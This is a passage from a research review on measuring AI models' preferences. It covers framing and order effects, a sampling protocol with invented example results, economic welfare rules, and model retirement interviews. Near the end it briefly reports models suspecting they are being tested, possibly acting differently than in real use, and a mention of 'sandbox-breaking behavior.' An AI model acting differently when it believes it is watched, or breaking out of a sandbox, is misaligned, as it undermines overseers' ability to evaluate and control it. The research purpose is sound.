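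All 12 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the trend may not have continued. The trend is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models have fewer preference cycles, because a model can rank its options consistently within each wording and still change the ranking when the wording changes.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Two experiments from 2026 support different answers. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, varying the order, the explanation requested, and whether the amounts were gains or losses. Order barely affected reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 often changed their choices when the order changed, and were more sensitive than people to the switch between gains and losses.

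The gain–loss result is harder to interpret than the order result. The researchers' measure treats a model as consistent if it picks a gamble in the gain version as often as it rejects it in the loss version. Suppose people choose the safe option 80% of the time with gains and 30% with losses, a typical human pattern. Their score would be

1 − |0.80 − (1 − 0.30)| = 0.90

A chooser who always took the safe option would score 0. The measure therefore gives people's usual reversal a higher score than a steady dislike of risk. This may explain why people seemed less sensitive to framing than conversational models.

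The reasoning models mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical chooser who always does so, compared with less than 0.5 for the leading conversational models. A model that multiplies each amount by its probability will get the same answer whichever order the gambles appear in, but it is then answering a question about preference with arithmetic. There is no such calculation for choosing between proofreading and writing a limerick.

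Ge and colleagues also compared open models before and after different stages of training. Models trained in mathematical reasoning consistently behaved like the reasoning group, while preference training had no systematic effect. The second result is evidence against preference training as a general cause of inconsistency, at least for choices between gambles.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on 30 business scenarios that can't be solved by multiplying probabilities, taken from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The models answered on a numerical scale, with and without a manipulation such as a gain or loss frame, ten times each. The manipulations moved GPT-5.1's answers by an average of 30% of the scale with reasoning on and 24% with it off. Across all four model families, reasoning models were slightly more affected than their non-reasoning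 counterparts, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.157).

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effects either. But GPT-5.1 used only about 118 reasoning tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620, so much longer reasoning might still help.

Of the six biases, only anchoring clearly ran in the same direction as in people. Answers moved towards a number in the prompt by 16% of the scale. Framing moved answers by 34% of the scale in the opposite direction to people, and did so in all seven models. This would be strong evidence against the models imitating people, but it rests on only five items, and Malberg and colleagues had found mostly human-like biases with the same benchmark. Scoring a scale the wrong way round could also reverse the effect in every model, so somebody should check the framing items by hand.

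The results of the two experiments are consistent if reasoning helps mainly when it leads to a rule or a calculation. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) offers limited support for this explanation. In decisions governed by rules, emotional stories produced no significant shift in two reasoning models, but the margins of error were about ten percentage points either way. None of these experiments tested whether reasoning reduces decoy effects.

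### Why training for consistency doesn't reveal a preference

Suppose a model chooses proofreading over the limerick in 60% of calls with one wording and 45% with another. A developer could train it to give the same answer to both by penalising the squared difference between the two log-odds:

penalty = (z₁ − z₂)²

The penalty is zero whenever the two are equal, whether the model chooses proofreading 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. The training objective therefore removes the contradiction without specifying which answer the model should keep.

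Where the model ends up depends on the details of the training. If each wording's log-odds can move freely and at the same rate, they will meet at their average. The starting values are 0.41 and −0.20, so the average is 0.10 and proofreading ends up with 53%. Now suppose the developer includes three wordings that each start at 45% and one that starts at 60%. The average falls to −0.05 and proofreading gets 49%, so the model now slightly favours the limerick. The developer's selection of wordings has decided the preference. (In a real network, the log-odds don't move independently, so the outcome is harder to predict.)

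A model could also become consistent by learning a simple rule, such as always choosing the shorter task. It would then pass every test that varies wording or order, but the rule might have had no influence on its choices before training. Buchanan and Foster showed that fine-tuning can install a chosen attitude to risk, so a preference that is stable after training may be one the developer chose.

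*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes the related point that correcting a cognitive bias requires deciding how to correct it. The correct answer determines the correction when the question is factual, but there may be no independent standard for a preference, and the model's earlier answers are themselves the conflicting evidence.

Instructions raise the same problem. Bini and colleagues made models somewhat more rational by telling them to think like an investor who maximises expected utility, but that instruction tells the model which standard to apply. General instructions to avoid bias can also reduce accuracy. In *CogBias* (2026), such instructions raised the average accuracy of three models on framing questions from 17.7% to 24.3%, but lowered it from 42.8% to 21.8% on questions about hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue immediate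 rewards.

### What has lasted from one generation to the next

Order effects have lasted longest. They appear in the original GPT-3, in the shopping agents of 2025 and in Claude Sonnet 5. But they are weak in some new models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

The framing effect in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem has been less stable. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) found that GPT-3, like people, gambled more often when the problem described deaths instead of lives saved. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), three chatbots also reversed their choice, but a few months later an updated version of Google's Bard gave the same answer to both descriptions. The update may have removed the effect in general, or Bard may have learned the answer to this one famous problem. Kraishan's reversed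 framing effect suggests that models can remain sensitive to framing even when the direction of the effect changes.

When the prompt included an unrelated example question, the certainty effect fell from 0.43 in text-davinci-003 to 0.20 in GPT-4, while the decoy effect for the more expensive product rose from 0.00 to 0.38. Valkanova and Yordanov also found decoy effects in GPT-4. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna but didn't isolate the effect of decoys, so their results can't extend this comparison to recent models.

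Conflicts between prices and choices are harder to follow over time. Ford and colleagues compared models from several developers, not successive versions of one model, so their results can't show a trend. The leaning towards "no" is well documented in chatbots of GPT-4o's time, but those results don't show whether it persists in their successors. Repeating the same paired questions on each new version would answer this, if the test also included new scenarios the model could not have learned from published papers.

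## How should preferences be elicited from AI systems?

To show that a model prefers proofreading letters to writing limericks, a researcher has to vary the order of the tasks, the wording, the particular letter and the method of asking, and decide in advance which results would count against the claim. A hundred answers to one prompt aren't enough, because the result may depend on any of these factors.

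### A protocol for one claim

The following plan uses 2,000 calls at temperature 1, each in a separate session. The claim is about kinds of task, so the researcher writes 20 pairs of tasks, each with a different letter and a different limerick topic. The researcher also writes five wordings of the request.

| Part | Design | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two tasks | 20 pairs × 5 wordings × 2 orders × 4 repeats | 800 |
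| Choice with a third task | 20 pairs × 5 wordings × 2 orders × 2 added tasks | 400 |
| Choice with consequences | 20 pairs × 5 wordings × 2 orders × 2 repeats | 400 |
| Separate ratings | 40 tasks × 5 wordings × 2 repeats | 400 |

The repeats measure response noise, and using both orders keeps a tendency to choose by position from favouring either task. The added task is a duller letter in half of the three-task prompts and a duller limerick in the other half. An attraction effect would make the system more likely to choose whichever original task the added one resembles. The added task always comes last, so the original two keep their positions.

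In the third part, the model has to do the task it picks, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The two-task prompts use the same pairs and wordings but don't require the model to do the task, so comparing the two parts shows whether that requirement changes the choice. The two tasks in a pair should need about the same amount of text. Otherwise, the model may be choosing the shorter one.

The consequences of a choice can also include what the model gives up by making it. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether five models acted with regard for other models' welfare in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 showed more regard when helping had a lower opportunity cost. They call this regard "apparent" because a model can help another for reasons unrelated to the other model's welfare.

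For the ratings, the model sees each task in a separate prompt and scores it out of ten. This is a different kind of measure from forced choice, where the model sees both tasks together. Asking the model to predict its own choice would add little, since self-prediction and forced choice agreed almost perfectly in Hung's experiment.

Every choice prompt lets the model answer that it has no preference. The researcher records those answers, along with refusals and replies that are malformed or cut off.

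### Reading the results

Suppose the calls produce these results. "Share" means proofreading's share of the answers that picked one of the original two tasks.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Picked proofreading / limerick | 59% / 28% of calls |
| No preference / refused | 9% / 4% of calls |
| Share when proofreading came first / second | 74% / 62% |
| Share under the lowest / highest of five wordings | 61% / 73% |
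| Share with a duller letter / limerick added | 69% / 66% |
| Share when the model had to do the work | 66% |
| Average rating, proofreading / limerick | 6.8 / 7.1 |

Proofreading's overall share in the two-task prompts is 68%, with a margin of error of about 10 points, mostly because there were only 20 pairs. The 12-point gap between the orders is a real order effect, because noise would typically produce a gap of only about 3 points. The 12-point gap between wordings is weaker evidence of an effect, since noise alone would usually separate the highest and lowest of five wordings by about 8 points. Neither adding tasks nor having to do the work made a clear difference.

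The ratings favor the other task over proofreading. If the 0.3 difference is well beyond noise, the researcher can say that the model usually picks proofreading when it has to choose, but not that it prefers proofreading no matter how it is asked.

### Spending a fixed budget

Varying the wording adds a term to Miller's formula for the variance of an average. If wordings affect all pairs alike, the variance of the average share is roughly

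P/p + W/w + N/c

P is the variance between pairs, W is the variance between wordings and N is the noise variance of a single answer. The numbers of pairs, wordings and calls are p, w and c. The table shows the typical error when every prompt appears in both orders, assuming standard deviations of 20 percentage points between pairs, 5 between wordings and 42 between single answers.

| Pairs | Wordings | Repeats | Calls | Typical error |
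|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 800 | 21 points |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 800 | 5.2 points |
| 20 | 5 | 40 | 8,000 | 5.0 points |
| 80 | 5 | 1 | 800 | 3.5 points |

Making ten times as many calls with the same 20 pairs reduces the error by only 0.2 points. Using 80 pairs reduces it by 1.7 points without any extra calls. A researcher who can write 80 good pairs should do so, and repeat only enough of the prompts to estimate the noise.

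The same reasoning applies to instruments. Hung used the variance components described earlier to project the reliability of other designs. The table compares four ways of dividing ten measurements, which averaged about four calls each. The last column applies the same components to a model's own ranking of outcomes.

| Instruments × repeats | Coefficient for differences between models | Coefficient for a model's own ranking |
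|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 2 × 5 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 5 × 2 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 10 × 1 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

Every row has ten measurements, so response noise contributes the same amount of error in each. Error from the choice of instrument shrinks only with more instruments, so spreading the ten measurements across more of them always helps. In the 2,000-call plan, halving the repeats in the first part would raise its typical error only from 5.2 to 5.4 points. It would also free 400 calls for a third instrument, such as asking how many extra lines of proofreading would make the two tasks equally attractive.

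But writing and checking a new instrument takes far more work than repeating an old one. Researchers usually require a coefficient of 0.80 before they use a measurement to decide an individual case. Hung estimates that reaching this level for differences between models would take about 38 instruments, with five repeats of each. By the same formula, a model's own ranking would need about 11. Hung counts only four families of instrument in the published work, and near-copies of an existing instrument would add less than the formula assumes. Until more exist, researchers should name the instrument in any claim about a model's preferences.

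### What to report

A report on the invented results could say: "In choices between 20 pairs of tasks, the model picked proofreading in 68% of the answers that named a task (95% interval 58% to 78%). The share was 74% when proofreading came first and 62% when it came second. Across five wordings, it ranged from 61% to 73%. The model expressed no preference in 9% of calls and refused in 4%. It rated limericks 0.3 points higher than proofreading." Readers also need the model version, the date, the temperature, the system prompt and whether the model could reason before answering.

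The interval should reflect the number of pairs as well as the number of calls. Yazan estimated uncertainty by resampling pairs of qualities instead of single answers, because a quality's score depends heavily on which others it is compared with. Yazan also corrected for the number of comparisons, since testing 32 qualities at the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two significant changes by chance. But Yazan ran each prompt only once, so the experiment covered many conditions without measuring response noise directly.

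Researchers should list failures separately for each model and instrument. In Hung's experiment, Hermes 3 reached the length limit in 32.4% of its responses, while no other model did so in more than 0.8%. A single failure rate for all eight models would have obscured this difference. When Hung recovered answers from the first line of the cut-off responses and repeated the analysis, the instrument's share of the variation rose only from 87.6% to 87.9%.

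Reports should also list the conditions that were held constant. Hung lists the deployment context and the wording among these, so the data can't show how much either matters. Hung also recorded the main analysis rules before collecting the data, including a rule to print the result expected without any instrument effect next to the headline figure. Recording the rules in advance makes it harder to pick the most striking analysis afterwards.

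### How to manufacture consistency

Careless procedures can make a weak preference look perfectly consistent. Suppose a model, in 100 calls, picks proofreading 33 times and a limerick 27 times, expresses no preference 30 times and refuses 10 times. Dropping the refusals raises proofreading's share from 33% to 37%. Also forbidding "no preference" raises it to 55% if those answers split in the same proportion as the others, and setting the temperature to zero raises it to 100%.

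Researchers who use temperature zero or force the model to answer should say so. They should also report how often the model gives each answer at an ordinary temperature, and which answers the procedure removed.

### When a contradiction remains

Better measurement can't resolve the conflict between the choices and the ratings in the example. Economists face the same problem when they judge what is good for people whose choices conflict. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a cautious rule, under which one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. A frame is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but the analyst considers irrelevant to its value, such as the order of the options.

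The following example puts one of theirs in terms of the three tasks.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Proofreading, limerick | Proofreading |
| Limerick, sorting | Limerick |
| Proofreading, sorting | Sorting |
| All three | Proofreading |

Proofreading ranks above the limerick because the system never picks the limerick when proofreading is available. The limerick ranks above sorting for the same reason. But proofreading and sorting remain unranked, since the system picks each of them once when both are available. If the system picked the limerick when the order of the first menu was reversed, proofreading and the limerick would be unranked as well.

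Without the last menu, the rule would rank proofreading above the limerick, the limerick above sorting, and sorting above proofreading, which is a cycle. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a cycle as long as the data include a choice from every finite menu. To apply the rule to a model, a researcher therefore needs choices from longer menus as well as from pairs.

Taken literally, the rule would rank almost no options for a language model, because at temperature 1 the model occasionally picks nearly every option. A workable version treats the most frequent pick in each prompt as the choice, and counts a near-tie as a choice of both. If the researcher also counts a higher rating as a choice, the rule leaves proofreading and the limerick in the worked example unranked.

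Testing more frames can only remove rankings. A careful researcher who tests many frames may end up with few rankings, while one who tests a single frame may get a complete list, so researchers have to report the number of frames with their results.

The rule also depends on what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A car is still red when another person picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. An arbitrary number shown to the chooser beforehand concerns only the act of choosing, so it is part of the frame. A task's position in a list is also clearly part of the frame. The audience for a school essay, which changed models' choices in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, is harder to classify because it may affect which answer is useful.

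### Correcting mistakes

To rank more options, the analyst can discard choices that seem to be mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel allow this if the analyst can justify it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) explains that the suspect choices are those made when something impaired the person's ability to take in information or carry out a decision.

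Other economists go further and estimate the preference a person would have without biases. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's earlier answers to a survey about health risks, but they conflict. The proposal is to fit a model that includes the usual human distortions, such as giving losses extra weight, and then set those distortions to zero. The resulting preferences are consistent, but only because the method assumes expected utility theory is the right standard.

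Infante and colleagues object that a consistent preference may not exist beneath the biases. They cite an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 if they already owned it and $3.12 if they were choosing between the mug and money. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether the higher valuation is too high or the lower one too low.

They also imagine a "SuperReasoner", an otherwise ordinary cafeteria customer with perfect intelligence, memory, information and self-control. Ordinary customers buy more of whatever the cafeteria displays prominently. Perfect reasoning would help SuperReasoner predict the effects of eating cream cake, but it might not settle how much to want it, so the cake's position could still affect the choice. If so, removing every reasoning error would not remove the inconsistency.

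Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends correction without assuming a perfectly rational agent inside each person. The defence relies on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. This answers the objection that correction depends on implausible psychology. But it doesn't determine which valuation of the mug to adopt, because $3.12 in both situations and $7.12 in both are equally coherent.

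Some mistakes are easier to identify. Infante and colleagues accept that a household paying more than necessary for exactly the same energy has probably made a mistake, because prices rank the options independently of its choice. The nearest equivalent for a model is misreading a prompt. When Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain, a researcher could have asked it separately which term describes worse pain. A wrong answer would justify discarding those choices. Without independent evidence of a mistake, the researcher should leave the options unranked.

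### Interviews before retirement

These problems already have practical consequences. Hung notes that Anthropic committed in November 2025 to question each model before retiring it and to publish the answers. Anthropic reports that in a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement and asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a pilot support page.

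Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. According to The Decoder, the model expressed a wish to keep sharing "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed enthusiastically.

The agreement is weaker evidence than the original wish, because the interviewer proposed the blog and models may agree to many friendly suggestions. To check this, an interviewer could propose a private archive, a blog and no further writing, each in a separate set of conversations. If the model accepted all three with equal enthusiasm, its answer would be little evidence that it wanted a blog in particular.

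A standard interview makes it easier to compare models, but it is still only one instrument. Hung ran an interview based on Anthropic's commitments, using 128 calls. It produced transcripts instead of scores, so Hung could not compare it with the other instruments, and the experiment does not show whether interviews agree with forced choices or with the points game. Researchers could turn each wish from an interview into a pair of options and test it with the protocol above.

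The Decoder notes that Anthropic acknowledges that context influences the answers. The company does not commit to acting on every preference, but considers it worthwhile to document preferences and consider them when the cost is low. This is a sensible policy when measurements are uncertain. Hung's instruments gave conflicting results about how models rank deletion, but keeping the weights is especially easy to justify because it leaves later decisions open.

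### Welfare assessments in system cards

Anthropic also assesses welfare before releasing a model. According to Yazan, the assessment in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included task preferences, conversations between copies of the model, and records of when a model ended a conversation. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports a "streamlined" assessment of the model's sentiment towards its circumstances and its affect during training and deployment. Sentiment scores can't show which option a model would choose, so they don't replace tests of preference.

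The most recent assessment covers Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that it contained few surprises. Agreement with earlier assessments would be better evidence of a stable result if the assessments had used different instruments, because a fixed procedure can repeat the same error for every model.

With newer models, researchers also have more reason to consider whether the test setting affects the answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Its Sonnet 5 card reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real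 use, although this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. Repeating or paraphrasing a question can't reveal such an effect if every version looks like a test. Researchers could place some of the choices inside ordinary work and compare the results with those from the test prompts.

Context can also change welfare answers. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 estimated a 41% chance that it deserves moral consideration, but gave a range of 15% to 35% after receiving internal documents and a draft of the system card. This isn't necessarily an inconsistency, because new information can justify revising an estimate. A control using documents of similar length but no relevant content would help separate the effect of the information from the effect of a longer prompt. Mowshowitz also reports that Mythos Preview told Anthropic's welfare team that its assessments could not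 be trusted, but that warning came from the same kind of conversation, so it is no more reliable than the model's other answers.

Training could also make welfare answers consistent. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answered welfare questions as if it had been trained on how to answer them, but stresses that the cause is unknown. If the model was trained this way, agreement across wordings might only reflect how widely the training generalised. Developers could help by disclosing whether a model's training included questions like those in the assessment.

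### Models as judges and stand-ins

Eliciting preferences is easier when a model acts for somebody else, because researchers can check its answers against that person's preferences. But Ford and colleagues point out that good final choices don't show that the model's answers to different prompts agree. An agent can choose well among flights that differ greatly and still assign unreliable values to similar ones.

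For a travel agent, Bernheim and Rangel's rule can work as a safety check. The agent asks the model for both the maximum prices and the surcharge. If both favour the same flight, the agent buys it, and if they clearly conflict, it asks the traveller. Such conflicts were fairly rare in Ford and colleagues' tests (2% to 13% of comparisons), so the agent wouldn't have to ask often.

Similar problems can arise when models judge other models' answers. Some judges score each answer alone, while others compare two, and developers may turn either kind of verdict into a single reward for training. Ford and colleagues note that the two kinds of verdict don't necessarily share a scale, though they did not test judges. A developer can collect both kinds for the same answers, repeat each comparison with the order reversed, and send conflicting verdicts to human reviewers. Scoring each answer separately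 prevents the other answers from influencing its score, but it may reduce accuracy, as it did when Rajput and colleagues asked a classifier a yes-or-no question about each label.

The reviewers' verdicts and the traveller's replies also show which method is more accurate. If the surcharge question predicts the traveller's choices better than the maximum prices do, the agent can rely on it more for that traveller. Researchers have no such outside check when they elicit a model's own preferences.
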